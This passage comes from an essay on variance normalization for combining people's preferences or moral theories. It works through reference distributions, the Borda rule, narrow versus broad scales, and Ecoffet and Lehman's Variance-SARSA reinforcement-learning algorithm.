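Sorting the options into kinds raises the same difficulty. Suppose we give each kind an equal share of the probability and divide that share equally among its members. If A and C would share a site by the river, while B and D would each have their own site, we might count three kinds. A and C then get one sixth each, and B and D get one third each. Ana's standard deviation is 43.7 and Ben's is 35.3, so B wins. If B and D share a site instead, A wins. Whoever chooses the kinds can therefore decide the result without explicitly choosing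 any probabilities.

The content of an option can also depend on the alternatives to it. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that on many moral views the value of an act may depend on what else the person could have done. Giving £10 to charity, for example, may look worse if giving £1,000 was just as easy. The same act may then have to count as a separate option for each set of alternatives, so acts that can occur in many such sets would be listed many times.

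### Outcomes, actions and policies

People who agree to give everything equal probability may still disagree about what the "everything" is. It could be outcomes, actions or policies.

Suppose the group can choose A now, choose D now, or postpone the decision and then have to choose between B and C. A uniform distribution over the four outcomes gives each 25%, and A and B tie. If we instead give equal probability to the actions available at each step, A and D get one third each, and B and C get one sixth each. Ana's standard deviation is then 45.0 and Ben's is 34.5, so B wins.

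A policy specifies what to do in every situation that may arise, which here means what to do now and what to choose if the group postpones. Three first steps and two second steps make six policies. Two lead to A, two to D, one to B and one to C, so giving each policy the same probability has the same result as acting at random at each step. But the two policies that lead to A are duplicates, because they differ only in what the group would do after postponing, and neither of them postpones. The same is true of the two that lead to D. Merging the duplicates leaves four policies with 25% each, and A and B tie again. Anyone who counts policies therefore needs to deal with duplicates from the start.

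Armstrong prefers policies because they are what the decision-maker controls. This is a good reason not to normalize over outcomes, which can also differ in ways that no choice affects. Suppose Lou values a sunny day at 100 and prefers option A to option B by 10. Sun and rain are equally likely whatever the group does. The four possible outcomes are worth 110, 10, 100 and 0 to Lou, with a standard deviation of 50.2, so the gap between A and B is 0.2 standard deviations. The weather averages out over policies, because Lou's chance of sun is the same under each. The standard deviation is then 5, so the gap is 2 standard deviations. Normalizing over outcomes would cut Lou's influence on the group's decisions by a factor of ten because Lou cares strongly about the weather.

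Policies have their own drawback. A policy's utility is an average over the situations it covers, so splitting one situation into several can change people's standard deviations.

### Options on a continuous scale

Many choices, such as the size of a budget, are made on a continuous scale, so there is no list of options to count. We can still spread the probability evenly over the scale, but the result depends on how we describe the scale.

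The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the classic illustration in 1889. He asked how likely it is that a random chord, a straight line between two points on a circle, is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The probability is 1/3 if we pick the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick its distance from the center at random, and 1/4 if we pick its midpoint at random from the area inside the circle. Each method spreads the probability evenly, but over something different.

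The same thing happens with options. Suppose Jo and Kim must agree on the size of a square garden, with sides of up to 100 meters. Jo wants to run along the edge, so her utility rises in proportion to the length of the side. Kim will do the weeding, so his utility falls in proportion to the area. If s is the side as a fraction of 100 meters, we can write Jo's utility as s and Kim's as −s². The normalized total is

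s/σ(Jo) − s²/σ(Kim),

which is highest when s = σ(Kim) / (2σ(Jo)).

| Probability spread evenly over | Jo's standard deviation | Kim's standard deviation | Best garden (square meters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| side length | 0.289 | 0.298 | 2,667 |
| area | 0.236 | 0.289 | 3,750 |

The second garden is 41% larger than the first, although Jo and Kim's preferences and the available gardens are the same in both cases. Range normalization gives 2,500 square meters under either description.

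Some versions of the problem have a principled answer. The physicist Edwin Jaynes argued in 1973 that Bertrand's question does not specify the size or position of the circle, so the answer should not depend on them, and only 1/2 meets that requirement. We can try the same approach with the garden by giving equal probability to equal proportional steps, so that the range from 10 to 20 meters gets the same probability as the range from 20 to 40. Side length and area then give the same distribution, because doubling the side always quadruples the area. But a side of 100 meters can be halved forever without reaching zero, so this distribution needs a smallest garden. The best garden is about 2,500 square meters if the smallest side is 10 meters and about 1,700 if it is 1 meter, so the decision depends on the size of a tiny garden that neither of them wants.

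If there are infinitely many options and they can be listed one by one, they cannot all have the same probability. The total would be infinite if that probability were positive and zero if it were zero, but it must be 1. Unequal probabilities can still work. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of infinitely many options with probabilities of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to 1/2. They count this as an advantage of variance normalization, since it can then handle many theories with no best or worst option, such as the view that adding happy people always makes the world better. Range normalization cannot handle these theories because it divides by the difference in value between the best and worst options.

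The probabilities must fall quickly enough for the variance to be finite, though. If the nth option has a probability of 1/2ⁿ and a utility of n, the variance is 2. If the utility doubles at each step instead, even the mean is infinite.

### Weighting by simplicity

Armstrong raises the alternative of letting a policy's probability depend on its complexity. This usually means writing each policy in a fixed language and halving its probability for every extra bit in its shortest description.

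Weighting options by description length handles duplicates without anyone having to identify them. If the description of building C needs one more bit to say whether it is green or grey, each version gets half of C's original probability, and the total stays the same. Ten such irrelevant yes-or-no details would divide C into 1,024 versions, each with 1/1,024 of its original probability. This weighting also works for infinite lists.

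The result now depends on the choice of language instead of the choice of list. If the descriptions of A and B are equally long, the winner depends on whether the language has a shorter description for C or for D. Switching between two general-purpose programming languages provably changes the length of any shortest description by no more than a fixed number of bits. But if that number is only 10, the ratio between two options' probabilities can change by a factor of up to 2²⁰, or about a million. There is also no general procedure for finding the shortest description, so a group would have to use an approximation.

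It is unclear why simplicity should affect people's say. Ivy's power over the options she objects to grows as their probability shrinks. So if she objected only to some elaborate plans, she would have much less power over them in a language that had a short word for each.

### The Borda rule has the same problem

Philosophers have debated this difficulty when discussing the Borda rule, which MacAskill and colleagues recommend for moral theories that rank options with no measure of how far apart they are. In their version, an option's score under a theory is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. They multiply each score by the credence in that theory and add up the results for each option.

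A case from the philosopher Graham Oddie illustrates the problem. A runaway train will kill five people. Sophie can do nothing, flip a switch so that the train kills one person on another track, or push a large man in front of the train. She has 40% credence in utilitarianism, which ranks the switch first, pushing second and doing nothing last. She has 30% credence in a simple Kantianism, which ranks doing nothing first and the other two equal, and 30% in a sophisticated Kantianism, which ranks doing nothing first, the switch second and pushing last. With three options, the switch scores 50, doing nothing 40 and pushing −90. If we count flipping the switch left and flipping it right as two options, doing nothing scores 60 and each flip scores 50, so by this scoring Sophie should let the five people die.

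MacAskill and colleagues solve this, too, by giving each option a probability, which they call its measure. An option's score is the chance that an option drawn at random using these probabilities is worse, minus the chance that it is better. Variance normalization needs the same kind of reference distribution. The original Borda rule uses one implicitly, by giving every option on the list the same probability. According to Nehring, every rule that meets a condition called ordinal efficiency works in a similar way. Each such rule maximizes a weighted average, over a set of comparison options, of the number of people who prefer the chosen option to each of them. The Borda rule is the case with equal weights.

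With this definition, splitting the switch leaves all the scores unchanged. MacAskill and colleagues add that their argument would work just as well if the three options began with unequal probabilities. That is true of the argument about splitting, but the probabilities still determine what Sophie should do. If pushing the man has probability c, doing nothing outscores flipping the switch by 20 − 70c. Sophie should therefore do nothing if c is below 2/7 (about 29%) and flip the switch if c is higher. No theory prefers pushing the man to flipping the switch, yet the choice between flipping the switch and doing nothing depends entirely on the probability given to pushing.

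That share might depend on how many places there are to stand on the bridge, or how many ways there are to push. Tarsney's *Vive la Différence?* treats an option as a list of non-moral properties and leaves open which properties should distinguish one option from another. Little in that paper depends on the answer, but a measure can't be defined without one. In a 2019 reply to MacAskill's work on the Borda rule, Tarsney doubted that any measure could be defined naturally without making the rule's recommendations implausibly sensitive to irrelevant facts about the situation. Tarsney instead proposed a rule based on a strong form of head-to-head victory. Head-to-head comparisons need no measure, since adding a copy of an option doesn't change which of the others would beat which, but they ignore how much better one option is than another.

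The objection also applies to variance normalization. In Ana and Ben's case, A's score minus B's score under the Borda rule is p(C) − p(D), so A wins if C is more probable than D. Variance normalization gives the same result whenever A and B are equally probable.

In one respect, variance normalization is less sensitive to the reference distribution than the Borda rule is. It uses the distribution only to set each person's unit, so changing the probabilities doesn't change the ratios between that person's utility gaps. The Borda rule uses the distribution to set the gaps themselves. With equal probabilities, it puts Ana's A as far above B as B is above D, although her real gaps are 10 and 90. A badly chosen distribution can give Ana too much or too little weight under either rule, but under the Borda rule it can also distort the relative sizes of her gaps.

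## Should the distribution reflect the decisions that will be faced?

If every option gets equal probability, the distribution depends on how the options are counted. An alternative is to give more weight to options that people expect to face more often. How this affects the scale depends on whether normalization is narrow or broad. Narrow normalization rescales everyone's utilities within each decision, using only the options available in it. Broad normalization fixes one scale for each person across all the decisions that might come up. Calculations in this section are original unless a source is named.

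### A new scale for every decision

When a decision has only two options, narrow normalization turns it into a majority vote. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the gap between the two options the same size for everyone who has a preference, so only the number of people on each side matters. Majority votes can produce cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that every narrow statistical method can do the same. They use three moral theories, R, S and T, which could equally be three groups of 40, 30 and 30 people.

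| Theory | Credence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| S | 0.3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| T | 0.3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

If the choice is between A and B, theories R and T favor B, and their credences add up to 0.7. If it is between B and C, R and S favor C, and their credences also add up to 0.7. If it is between A and C, S and T favor A, and their credences add up to 0.6. So the decision-maker picks B over A, C over B, and A over C.

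A single broad scale removes the cycle. If A, B and C each have probability one third, the three theories have the same variance, because each assigns the numbers 0, 1 and 2 in some order. We can therefore add up the original numbers, weighted by credence.

| Choice | Narrow scores | Narrow choice | Broad scores | Broad choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0.3 and 0.7 | B | 0.9 and 1.0 | B |
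| B or C | 0.3 and 0.7 | C | 1.0 and 1.1 | C |
| A or C | 0.6 and 0.4 | A | 0.9 and 1.1 | C |

The two methods disagree only about A and C. The gap between these options is 2 for R and 1 for each of S and T. The broad scale keeps that difference, so R's weighted gap of 0.4 × 2 outweighs the combined 0.6 × 1 for S and T. Any fixed distribution, whether or not its probabilities are equal, gives each option one total score, so the resulting ranking can't contain a cycle.

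Narrow normalization also chooses C when all three options are available, so deleting B, which it would not have chosen anyway, switches its choice from C to A. MacAskill and colleagues accept that narrow methods violate this condition, called Contraction Consistency, but doubt that it matters much. One worry is that somebody could exploit the cycle. A group holding A would pay a little to swap it for B, then a little more to swap B for C, and would finally swap C for a slightly worse version of A. MacAskill and colleagues cite the philosopher Arif Ahmed's 2017 argument that agents with cyclical preferences can avoid this trap. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, replies that Ahmed's defense fails if the agent does even a little backward induction, which means working out the last choice first and reasoning back from it.

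The other worry is tactical voting. MacAskill and colleagues answer that moral theories, unlike voters, cannot hide their preferences. That is a good answer for one person who is unsure about ethics, but not for a group of people, who can hide theirs.

Narrow scales also bring back the problem of duplicates. Splitting an option's probability among its versions works when the versions are finer descriptions of the same option, but Gustafsson points out that it doesn't work when a new option with the same value becomes available. Suppose a second site for building C comes on the market, and everyone values a building there exactly as they value C. If the five options are equally probable in advance, a narrow scale gives each of them 20% whenever all five are available. Ana's weight relative to Ben's is then 1.23, and A beats B. When the second site is off the market, A and B tie. A broad scale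 ranks A and B the same way in both cases because it doesn't depend on which options are available.

### Decisions that matter more to some people

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think a more important argument for broad scales than the cycle is that some decisions matter more to one theory than to another. Whether to tell a lie, for example, may be a minor question for a utilitarian and a major one for a Kantian. Narrow scales can't represent this, because they make every decision equally important to all theories.

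Suppose Mia and Nils disagree about a library and a park. The two library options differ in utility by 10 for Mia and 1 for Nils, and the two park options differ by 1 for Mia and 10 for Nils. Narrow normalization produces a tie on both decisions. If they settle both by coin toss, each can expect to gain 5 from the decision they care about more and 0.5 from the other, or 5.5 in total. Under broad normalization with both decisions equally likely, Mia and Nils have the same variance, so Mia gets her way on the library, Nils gets his on the park, and each gains 10.

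Ecoffet and Lehman observed this sensitivity to stakes in their trained agent. In the trolley problem without the doomsday option, the agent needed less credence in utilitarianism to pull the switch as X, the number of people in the trolley's path, rose. As a one-shot illustration, suppose X is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10 and we average each theory's variance over those ten cases. An agent then pulls the switch when its credence in utilitarianism exceeds 0.84 for X = 2, 0.57 for X = 5 and 0.37 for X = 10. A narrow scale would put the threshold at 0.50 in all three cases.

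MacAskill and colleagues again reply that there is no fact about which of two incomparable theories has more at stake. But the case of Mia and Nils doesn't depend on such a fact. Mia's own preferences between gambles show that the library matters ten times as much to her as the park. Narrow normalization discards this information, which leaves both Mia and Nils worse off.

Gustafsson gives a case in which narrow normalization goes wrong by the standards of every theory involved. Suppose someone has a credence of one half in each of two theories and knows that a forthcoming paper will raise her credence in one of them to 0.6. If the paper supports the first theory, she will have to choose between a compromise, worth 4 on both theories, and an option worth 5 on the first theory and 1 on the second. If it supports the second theory, she will face the same choice with the 5 and the 1 swapped.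 Either way there are two options, so a narrow scale makes her follow the theory with a credence of 0.6 and reject the compromise. If a theory is true, the chance that the paper supports it is 0.6, so the expected value of this plan on each theory is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, compared with 4 for always compromising.

A broad scale covering both possible choices would recommend the compromise each time. Gustafsson rejects that solution too, because it makes the right choice depend on options the decision-maker can no longer reach, and because it is hard to see why the moment when she fixed the scale should have a special status later. This objection is stronger for one person's conscience than for a group. People who must share decisions for years have reason to agree on weights at the start and keep to them, since nobody yet knows whom a later change would favor.

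### The cost of a broad scale

To use a broad scale, we need to know roughly how an option compares with everything else that might come up, and often we have very little idea. A narrow scale requires only a list of the options at hand. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues still prefer broad normalization, because they want to say what the correct choice is, whether or not anyone can easily work it out. They treat advice for real decision-makers as a separate question.

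*Moral Uncertainty*, by MacAskill and colleagues, tentatively favors narrow scales instead, for two reasons. The first is that people can use them, at least approximately. The second is that they limit a problem the book calls infectious incomparability, in which a theory's inability to compare certain options threatens to leave the overall ranking undefined, even for someone who gives the theory little credence. A narrow scale at least keeps those options from affecting decisions in which they aren't available. The book adds that a reader who finds the violation of Contraction Consistency a compelling objection to narrow scales could reasonably choose a broad one.

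For a group of people with complete preferences, the second reason doesn't apply, but the practical one does. The practical reason is serious because a group that has to make a decision can't use a standard of correctness that nobody can apply. How strong this reason is depends on how predictable the group's decisions are. A housing association that votes on repairs every month knows much more about its future decisions than a philosopher knows about every option anyone could face.

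### Before and after learning

A broad scale depends on someone's expectations about which decisions will come up. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend using the decision-maker's fundamental prior, the probabilities she would assign before taking any evidence into account. Subjective Bayesians consider this prior a fact about her psychology, while objective Bayesians hold that rationality constrains it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues take no side. A group has no psychology of its own, so it would have to agree on a prior or find an objective one.

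A fixed prior does not reflect what people learn. Suppose Ana, Ben and their neighbors initially assign 25% probability to each of the four options, and a survey then shows that D, the option Ana hates, is physically impossible. With a fixed prior, Ana's standard deviation stays at 40.6 and A still ties with B, even though nearly all of her variance comes from an option that can't happen. If the group updates instead, A, B and C get one third each. Ana's standard deviation falls to 4.7 and Ben's rises to 45.0, so her weight relative to his rises from 1 to 9.5 and A wins easily.

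Updating can change the weights midway and make the group regret a decision. Suppose building road A would make D more likely to be proposed later, and building road B would do the same for C. If the group builds A, the probabilities of A, B, C and D become 45%, 45%, 2% and 8%. On the new scale B scores 0.71 and A scores 0.38, so the group wishes it had built B. If it builds B, the probabilities of C and D are swapped, A scores higher, and the group wishes it had built A.

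Changing weights can also leave everybody worse off in expectation. Suppose news is equally likely to make C or D the more probable of the two unwanted options, so that Ana's relative weight becomes either 1.85 or 0.54. The group then faces a choice that was too unlikely in advance to affect anyone's variance. One option is worth 5 to Ana and nothing to Ben, another is worth 5 to Ben and nothing to Ana, and a compromise is worth 3 to each. With a weight of 1.85, Ana's favorite beats the compromise by 9.25 to 8.55. With a weight of 0.54, Ben's favorite wins. Before the news, each can therefore expect 2.5, whereas with the weights fixed at 1 the compromise wins either way and each gets 3.

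This example illustrates a theorem in *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) about a machine that acts over time for two people who share the same beliefs. The machine's policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if it maximizes a weighted sum of their expected utilities with the same weights at every step. The theorem doesn't determine which weights to choose, but it is a good reason to keep them fixed once chosen.

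Gustafsson objects that what a conscientious person should do now can't plausibly depend on her past priors. Following the economist Marcus Pivato, Gustafsson also complains that MacAskill and colleagues add probabilities over options ad hoc, because their method needs them, and never justify them. This complaint is too strong, because the voting-power theorem gives a reason to weight options by the chance that they will be available. But the theorem doesn't settle when to assess that chance. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say their formal arguments would work equally well with updated beliefs.

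### When people hold different priors

Their answer to the worry that people have different priors is that anyone who adds up utilities under uncertainty already needs one set of probabilities for the whole group. This is true, but variance normalization needs shared probabilities even when the outcomes are certain. Suppose Ana and Ben know exactly what A and B would bring. If their units of utility were already settled, they could compare the two totals without any probabilities. With variance normalization, they first have to agree on how likely C and D are.

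They may not find that easy, since each of them gains from a particular answer.

Disagreement also weakens the case for fixed weights. If the two people in *Servant of Many Masters* have different beliefs, some Pareto-optimal policies require weights that shift over time. According to the earlier paper *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), the weights must shift in proportion to how well each person predicted what the machine observes. Suppose Ana thinks there is an 80% chance of rain tomorrow and Ben thinks there is a 20% chance. Starting from equal weights, Ana's would become four times Ben's if it rains, and the reverse if it stays dry. Both favor this in advance because each expects to gain. The shift resembles a bet and does not depend on variance. Updating the reference distribution instead changes the weights according to which options have become more probable, so it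 can favor the person who predicted worse.

A group could instead merge its members' beliefs. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) shows that, under some mild conditions, a group can behave as a rational agent, both in a single choice and as it learns, only by combining its members' values in a weighted sum and their beliefs geometrically. Combining beliefs geometrically means multiplying probabilities instead of averaging them. Suppose Ana puts C at 8% and D at 2%, Ben puts C at 2% and D at 8%, and both put A and B at 45%. With equal influence, the merged probabilities of C and D are both proportional to √(0.08 × 0.02) = 0.04, so A and B tie. One drawback is that anyone who gives an option zero probability removes it from the merged distribution. If Ana did this to D, A would win. Dietrich's theorem concerns how a group should evaluate its options, but if the group also used the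 merged beliefs to set the scale, it would at least not have to settle the probabilities twice.

### The decisions a system will face

For a system that decides on behalf of many people, the natural broad distribution is the expected deployment distribution, which gives the share of the system's decisions that will be of each kind and the probabilities of the options within each kind. For example, a system that runs a shared building might set the heating every day, allocate meeting rooms every hour and close a staircase for repairs once a year.

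Ecoffet and Lehman come closest to putting this into practice. They note that earlier work on variance normalization did not say what to take the variance of when decisions come in sequence. For each moral theory, their agent computes the variance of the values of the actions available in a situation, weighting each action equally. It then averages these variances over the situations it meets while following its own policy. An action's value includes the value of its expected consequences under the theory, so a small step with grave consequences counts as important. They also show that, under certain assumptions, a version of this rule results from Nash voting if each theory chooses only the scale and zero point of its values instead of casting votes freely.

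An expected deployment distribution is a forecast that people can check against records, unlike a distribution based on the "size" of each option. It is also a compromise between a fixed prior and constant updating, because the designers can use all the evidence they have before the system starts, then keep the weights fixed for an agreed period. Situations in which everyone is indifferent don't affect the relative weights, since they dilute everyone's average in the same proportion. The designers therefore need to forecast only the relative frequencies of the other situations.

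Weighting each action equally brings back the problem of duplicates, since several actions may lead to the same result. Someone still has to choose which decisions to include in the forecast, a version of what decision theorists call the small-worlds problem. The situations a system faces also depend partly on what it does, so its behavior can feed back into the weights.

### Two ways of pooling decisions

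Suppose situation s comes up with probability q(s), and a person's utilities for the options in it have variance σ(s)². We can combine these variances into one number for each person in two obvious ways.

One is to take the variance of whole policies, as Armstrong does. A policy's expected utility is the sum over situations of q(s) times the utility of the option it chooses there. If every policy is equally probable, a random policy's choice in one situation is independent of its choice in another, so the variances add up. Multiplying a quantity by q(s) multiplies its variance by q(s)², so the policy variance is

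Σ q(s)² σ(s)².

The other is to average the variances within situations:

Σ q(s) σ(s)².

Ecoffet and Lehman use this average variance. It also matches the definition of broad normalization that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer, which takes the expected variance over the sets of options that the decision-maker might face. The proof of their voting-power theorem supports it too. Before they assume that options become available independently of one another, their formula for a theory's expected gain sums squared gaps only between options in the same decision, weighted by the probability of that decision. This sum is proportional to the average variance if every decision has the same number of options.

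Pooling the options from all the situations into one list would be a mistake. The variance of that list is the average variance within situations plus the variance of the situations' means, so it depends partly on how much a person cares about which situation arises. Lou, who loves sunny days, would again lose influence over the choice between A and B because of the weather.

The difference between the two formulas matters for Armstrong's objection in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*. Suppose we distinguish two versions of a situation by something nobody cares about, such as the color of ink in a proposal or whether the light from a distant star is slightly redder than expected. This should not affect anybody's weight, but Armstrong shows that it does affect variance normalization over policies. Armstrong considers this a big worry because it means we can't consider only the relevant facts.

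Suppose that Mia now cares only about the library and Nils only about the park, that each matter comes up half the time, and that each person has a standard deviation of 5 for the matter they care about. Both have a policy variance of 0.5² × 25 = 6.25. Now suppose we notice that half the park proposals are in black ink and half are in blue. The park becomes two situations with a probability of 0.25 each, and Nils's policy variance falls to 2 × 0.25² × 25 = 3.125. His weight relative to Mia's rises by 41%. With a hundred equally common inks, his weight would be ten times hers. A random policy chooses separately for each color, so its good and bad choices partly cancel out, and Nils appears to have less at stake.

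The split doesn't change the average variance. Nils's is 0.5 × 25 = 12.5 before the split and 2 × 0.25 × 25 = 12.5 after it. Cutting a situation into n equal parts divides its contribution to the policy variance by n but leaves its contribution to the average variance the same. Armstrong's objection is therefore a good reason to reject the policy variance, but it doesn't count against variance normalization itself.

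The average variance is also less sensitive to bad forecasts. If every frequency is wrong by at most a factor of k, each person's average variance is wrong by at most a factor of k, and the ratio of two people's weights changes by at most a factor of k. With the policy variance, both limits are k². If library decisions are forecast to be twice as common as park decisions but turn out to be half as common, the ratio of Mia's weight to Nils's changes by a factor of 2 under the average variance and 4 under the policy variance.

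Because both formulas involve squaring, they give more weight to a person whose stakes are spread over many situations than to someone with the same total stake in one situation. A person's stake in a situation is the gap in utility between its two options multiplied by the probability that it comes up, which is how much the choice there changes a policy's expected utility. Suppose Omar has a single stake of 1, and Petra has 100 independent stakes of 0.01. For each of them, the best policy is better than the worst by 1, so range normalization gives them equal weight. But a random policy gives Omar everything or nothing, while it almost always gives Petra about half of what she wants. Omar's policy variance is therefore 0.5² = 0.25, and Petra's is only 100 × 0.005² = 0.0025. Their standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.05, so variance normalization counts each unit of Petra's utility ten times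 as much as one of Omar's.

Under the average variance, the result depends on how common the situations are, because a stake of t in a situation with probability q contributes t²/(4q) to the average.

| How often the situations come up | Petra's relative weight, policy variance | Petra's relative weight, average variance | Petra's relative weight, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 101 situations are equally common | 10 | 10 | 1 |
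| Petra's 100 together are as common as Omar's one | 10 | 1 | 1 |

In the bottom row, Petra's hundred situations might differ only in the color of ink, and the average variance treats her exactly like Omar. In the top row, each of her concerns comes up as often as Omar's but matters a hundredth as much, and her weight is ten times his. A package deal that gives Omar what he wants would then go through only if Petra lost fewer than ten of her hundred stakes.

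The voting-power argument supports this result, because Petra gains very little each time she tips a decision and her weight has to rise to compensate. Someone who thinks equal total stakes should mean equal weight would prefer range normalization or the mean absolute difference averaged within situations, both of which give Petra and Omar the same weight in either row.

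## What if people's favourites or the system's own behaviour supply the distribution?

Somebody has to choose the probabilities whether a group counts options or forecasts its decisions. Two proposals instead take the probabilities from the problem itself. One uses the options people like best, and the other uses the situations a system reaches as it acts. Calculations in this section are original unless a source is named.

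### One party's favorite, drawn at random

A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* suggested replacing the uniform distribution over policies with the rule "Pick the preferred policy of a random theory". An option's probability is then the share of people who rank it first, or the share of credence in theories that do.

For Ana and Ben, this gives A and B 50% each, and C and D nothing. Both standard deviations are 5, so A and B tie on 2, and C and D score −18. Listing C ten times changes nothing, because C is nobody's favourite. Neither does listing A in two colours, because Ana's 50% still goes to A in one colour or the other.

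*Best utility normalisation method to date?* uses the same distribution, which Armstrong calls the "random dictator" policy, but equalizes across parties the gap between the utility of a party's best option and its average utility under that distribution, as in max-mean normalization. The distribution never includes an option that everybody objects to, and it does not depend on how anyone labels or counts the options.

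The group uses the lottery's odds only to set the scale and doesn't hold the lottery itself. Ecoffet and Lehman point out that holding it would be dangerous, because a theory with a tiny credence might favor a disaster. If the credence is 0.1% and an agent draws a theory at each of 1,000 steps, there is a 63% chance that it follows that theory at least once. The lottery also never picks a compromise that is nobody's first choice, but adding up the scaled utilities can. In Armstrong's example, each of n parties rates its own favorite at 1, a shared second choice at 1/2 and everything else at 0. All the parties get the same unit, so the shared choice scores n/2 against 1 for each favorite, and wins if there are more than two parties. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the same result.

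### A small party can bring an option back

Suppose a third party with 1% credence likes C best and is indifferent among the other options, while Ana and Ben have 49.5% each. C then has a probability of 0.01, which makes Ana's weight 2.14 times Ben's, as it was when the list had C but not D. Adding the third party therefore makes A win easily, even though that party has no preference between A and B.

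At least the effect shrinks as the party gets smaller. At 0.1% credence, Ana's relative weight is 1.17, whereas under range normalization over the Pareto frontier it would be 10 however small the party was. The improvement is smaller when the option is more extreme. In the doomsday trolley problem with ten people at risk, a theory with 0.1% credence that favors doomsday raises the share of the remaining credence that utilitarianism needs from 50% to 67%. If all three options count equally, the share rises to 77%.

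### Ties, near-ties and false favorites

Someone with several favorites has no single option to contribute. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo have equal shares, and Cleo rates A and C at 50 and the other two options at −50. Ana and Ben have equal weight if Cleo's third of the probability goes to A, but Ana's weight is 9.5 times Ben's if it goes to C. If Cleo's share is split evenly, an option that comes in several versions gets more of it, so the distribution again depends on how options are counted. People who are indifferent between all the options raise the same difficulty. If each of their shares is spread evenly over all the options, a large number of indifferent people pushes the distribution back towards equal probabilities.

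A different problem arises when someone likes every party's favourite equally. Suppose a compromise K is worth 8 to both Ana and Ben. It scores 3.2 against 2 for A or B, so it wins. Now Quinn joins, rating A and B at 1 and K at 0. Only A and B have any probability, so Quinn's standard deviation is zero, and normalizing Quinn's utilities means dividing by zero. Armstrong considers the same division by zero and concludes that the group must choose one of that person's best options, using everybody else's preferences only to decide among those. Quinn can therefore veto K, even if Quinn is one person in a thousand and only slightly dislikes it.

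Armstrong worries more about double counting. A majority's favorite dominates the draw, so the majority's average under the draw is already close to its best. Dividing by the small gap between them scales up the majority's utilities, when the majority already has more credence. Suppose two parties with shares of 90% and 10% each rate their own favorite at 10 and the other's at 0. Their gaps are 1 and 9, so a compromise that both rate equally wins only if they rate it above 9.88. Armstrong is unsure how serious this is. Variance normalization avoids the double counting in this case because both parties have a standard deviation of 3, so the compromise wins if they rate it above 9.

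With more than two parties, however, variance normalization can overweight minorities. Suppose 52% of a group care only about getting A, 28% about B and 20% about C. Each person rates their favourite at 1 and the other two at 0. If a share c of the group favours an option, each supporter's utility has a standard deviation of √(c(1 − c)), so the option's total score is c/√(c(1 − c)) = √(c/(1 − c)). The scores are 1.04 for A, 0.62 for B and 0.50 for C. Now add a plan K that is worth 0.99 to the supporters of B and C and nothing to the supporters of A. K scores 1.11 and beats A, even though a majority of the group prefers A.

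If K were worth 1.01 to those supporters instead of 0.99, it would be their favourite. The draw would then contain only A and K, K would score 0.96, and A would win, so the supporters would lose because they liked K slightly more. With a fixed distribution, a small change in someone's utilities can change their weight only slightly, but here it can replace the whole distribution.

People could also exploit the rule by naming false favorites. A commenter on *Best utility normalisation method to date?* notes that a party might submit something slightly worse for itself to distort another party's scale, and that two parties might agree on an option to submit. Suppose fifty people are like Ana and fifty like Ben, and five of those like Ana name C. Ben's standard deviation rises to 21.3, and A beats B by more than four to one. Taking the favorites from everyone's reported utilities does little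 to prevent this. The five can rate C at 11 and A at 10 without any risk of getting C, because people like Ben dislike it so much. If five people like Ben name D in return, A and B tie again, but the unwanted options are back in the distribution. The objection about false favorites does not apply to moral theories.

### Measuring from what is actually chosen

The commenter who proposed drawing a random favorite preferred a more ambitious idea, "max-actual" normalization. This would give every party the same gap in utility between its best policy and the policy that the group actually follows. The weights would depend on the policy and the policy on the weights, so the group would need to find weights and a policy that are consistent with each other. The commenter had argued that a party that was doing well would lose weight, but later withdrew the argument because of a sign error. Such a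 party would gain weight, because its gap is small and dividing by a small gap gives a large weight. If the group chooses A, Ana's gap is zero and her weight is infinite.

By 2021, Ecoffet and Lehman had built a system with a similar loop, although in theirs the weights affect which situations the system reaches, and those situations in turn affect the weights. They trained the agents in their trolley experiments with this algorithm, Variance-SARSA.

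### How Variance-SARSA works

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions lead to high total reward. Variance-SARSA replaces the single reward with a separate choice-worthiness score for each moral theory and combines the theories as follows.

1. For each theory i, a small neural network estimates Q(s, a), the total choice-worthiness to expect, by that theory's standards, if the agent takes action a in situation s and then continues with its compromise policy.
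2. In each situation, the algorithm computes the mean and variance of Q over the k available actions, giving each action the same weight.
3. It averages these variances over the situations that the agent visits. A second network learns this average for each theory.
4. It subtracts the theory's mean for the current situation from each Q, divides by the square root of the theory's average variance, and multiplies by the credence in the theory. The agent takes the action with the highest total.

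The algorithm also adds one millionth to each average variance to avoid dividing by zero. At the start of training the agent acts at random 10% of the time, and this rate eventually falls to zero.

The credences change in every training episode, and all the networks receive them as inputs. A designer can therefore revise the credences later without retraining the agent. The second network needs them because the credences affect what the agent does, and therefore which situations are included in the average.

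Step 1 specifies the compromise policy because ordinary Q-learning would assume that each theory gets its favourite action at every later step. In a trolley problem from Ecoffet and Lehman, the agent must lie to a guard before it can push a large man onto the track. Utilitarianism gives the lie no weight, and deontology counts it as wrong but much less wrong than the push. With Q-learning, utilitarianism votes strongly for lying because its vote is calculated as if the push will follow. Deontology then often wins the next vote, so the agent lies and saves nobody, which both theories rate below an available alternative. Variance-SARSA instead updates its estimates using the action the agent actually takes next. With this change, the agent rarely told the useless lie, and Ecoffet and Lehman attribute the remaining cases to unstable training.

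### Where the formula comes from

Ecoffet and Lehman derive the divisor from a voting budget, much as a cap on squared votes leads to variance normalization for a single decision. An episode has n steps with k actions at each, and every theory has a total budget of nk. A theory's vote for action a in situation s must have the form

V(s, a) = (Q(s, a) − β(s)) / α,

and each vote costs its square. A theory can choose a different β for every situation but only one α for the whole episode, so it can't exaggerate its preferences in some situations and hide them in others.

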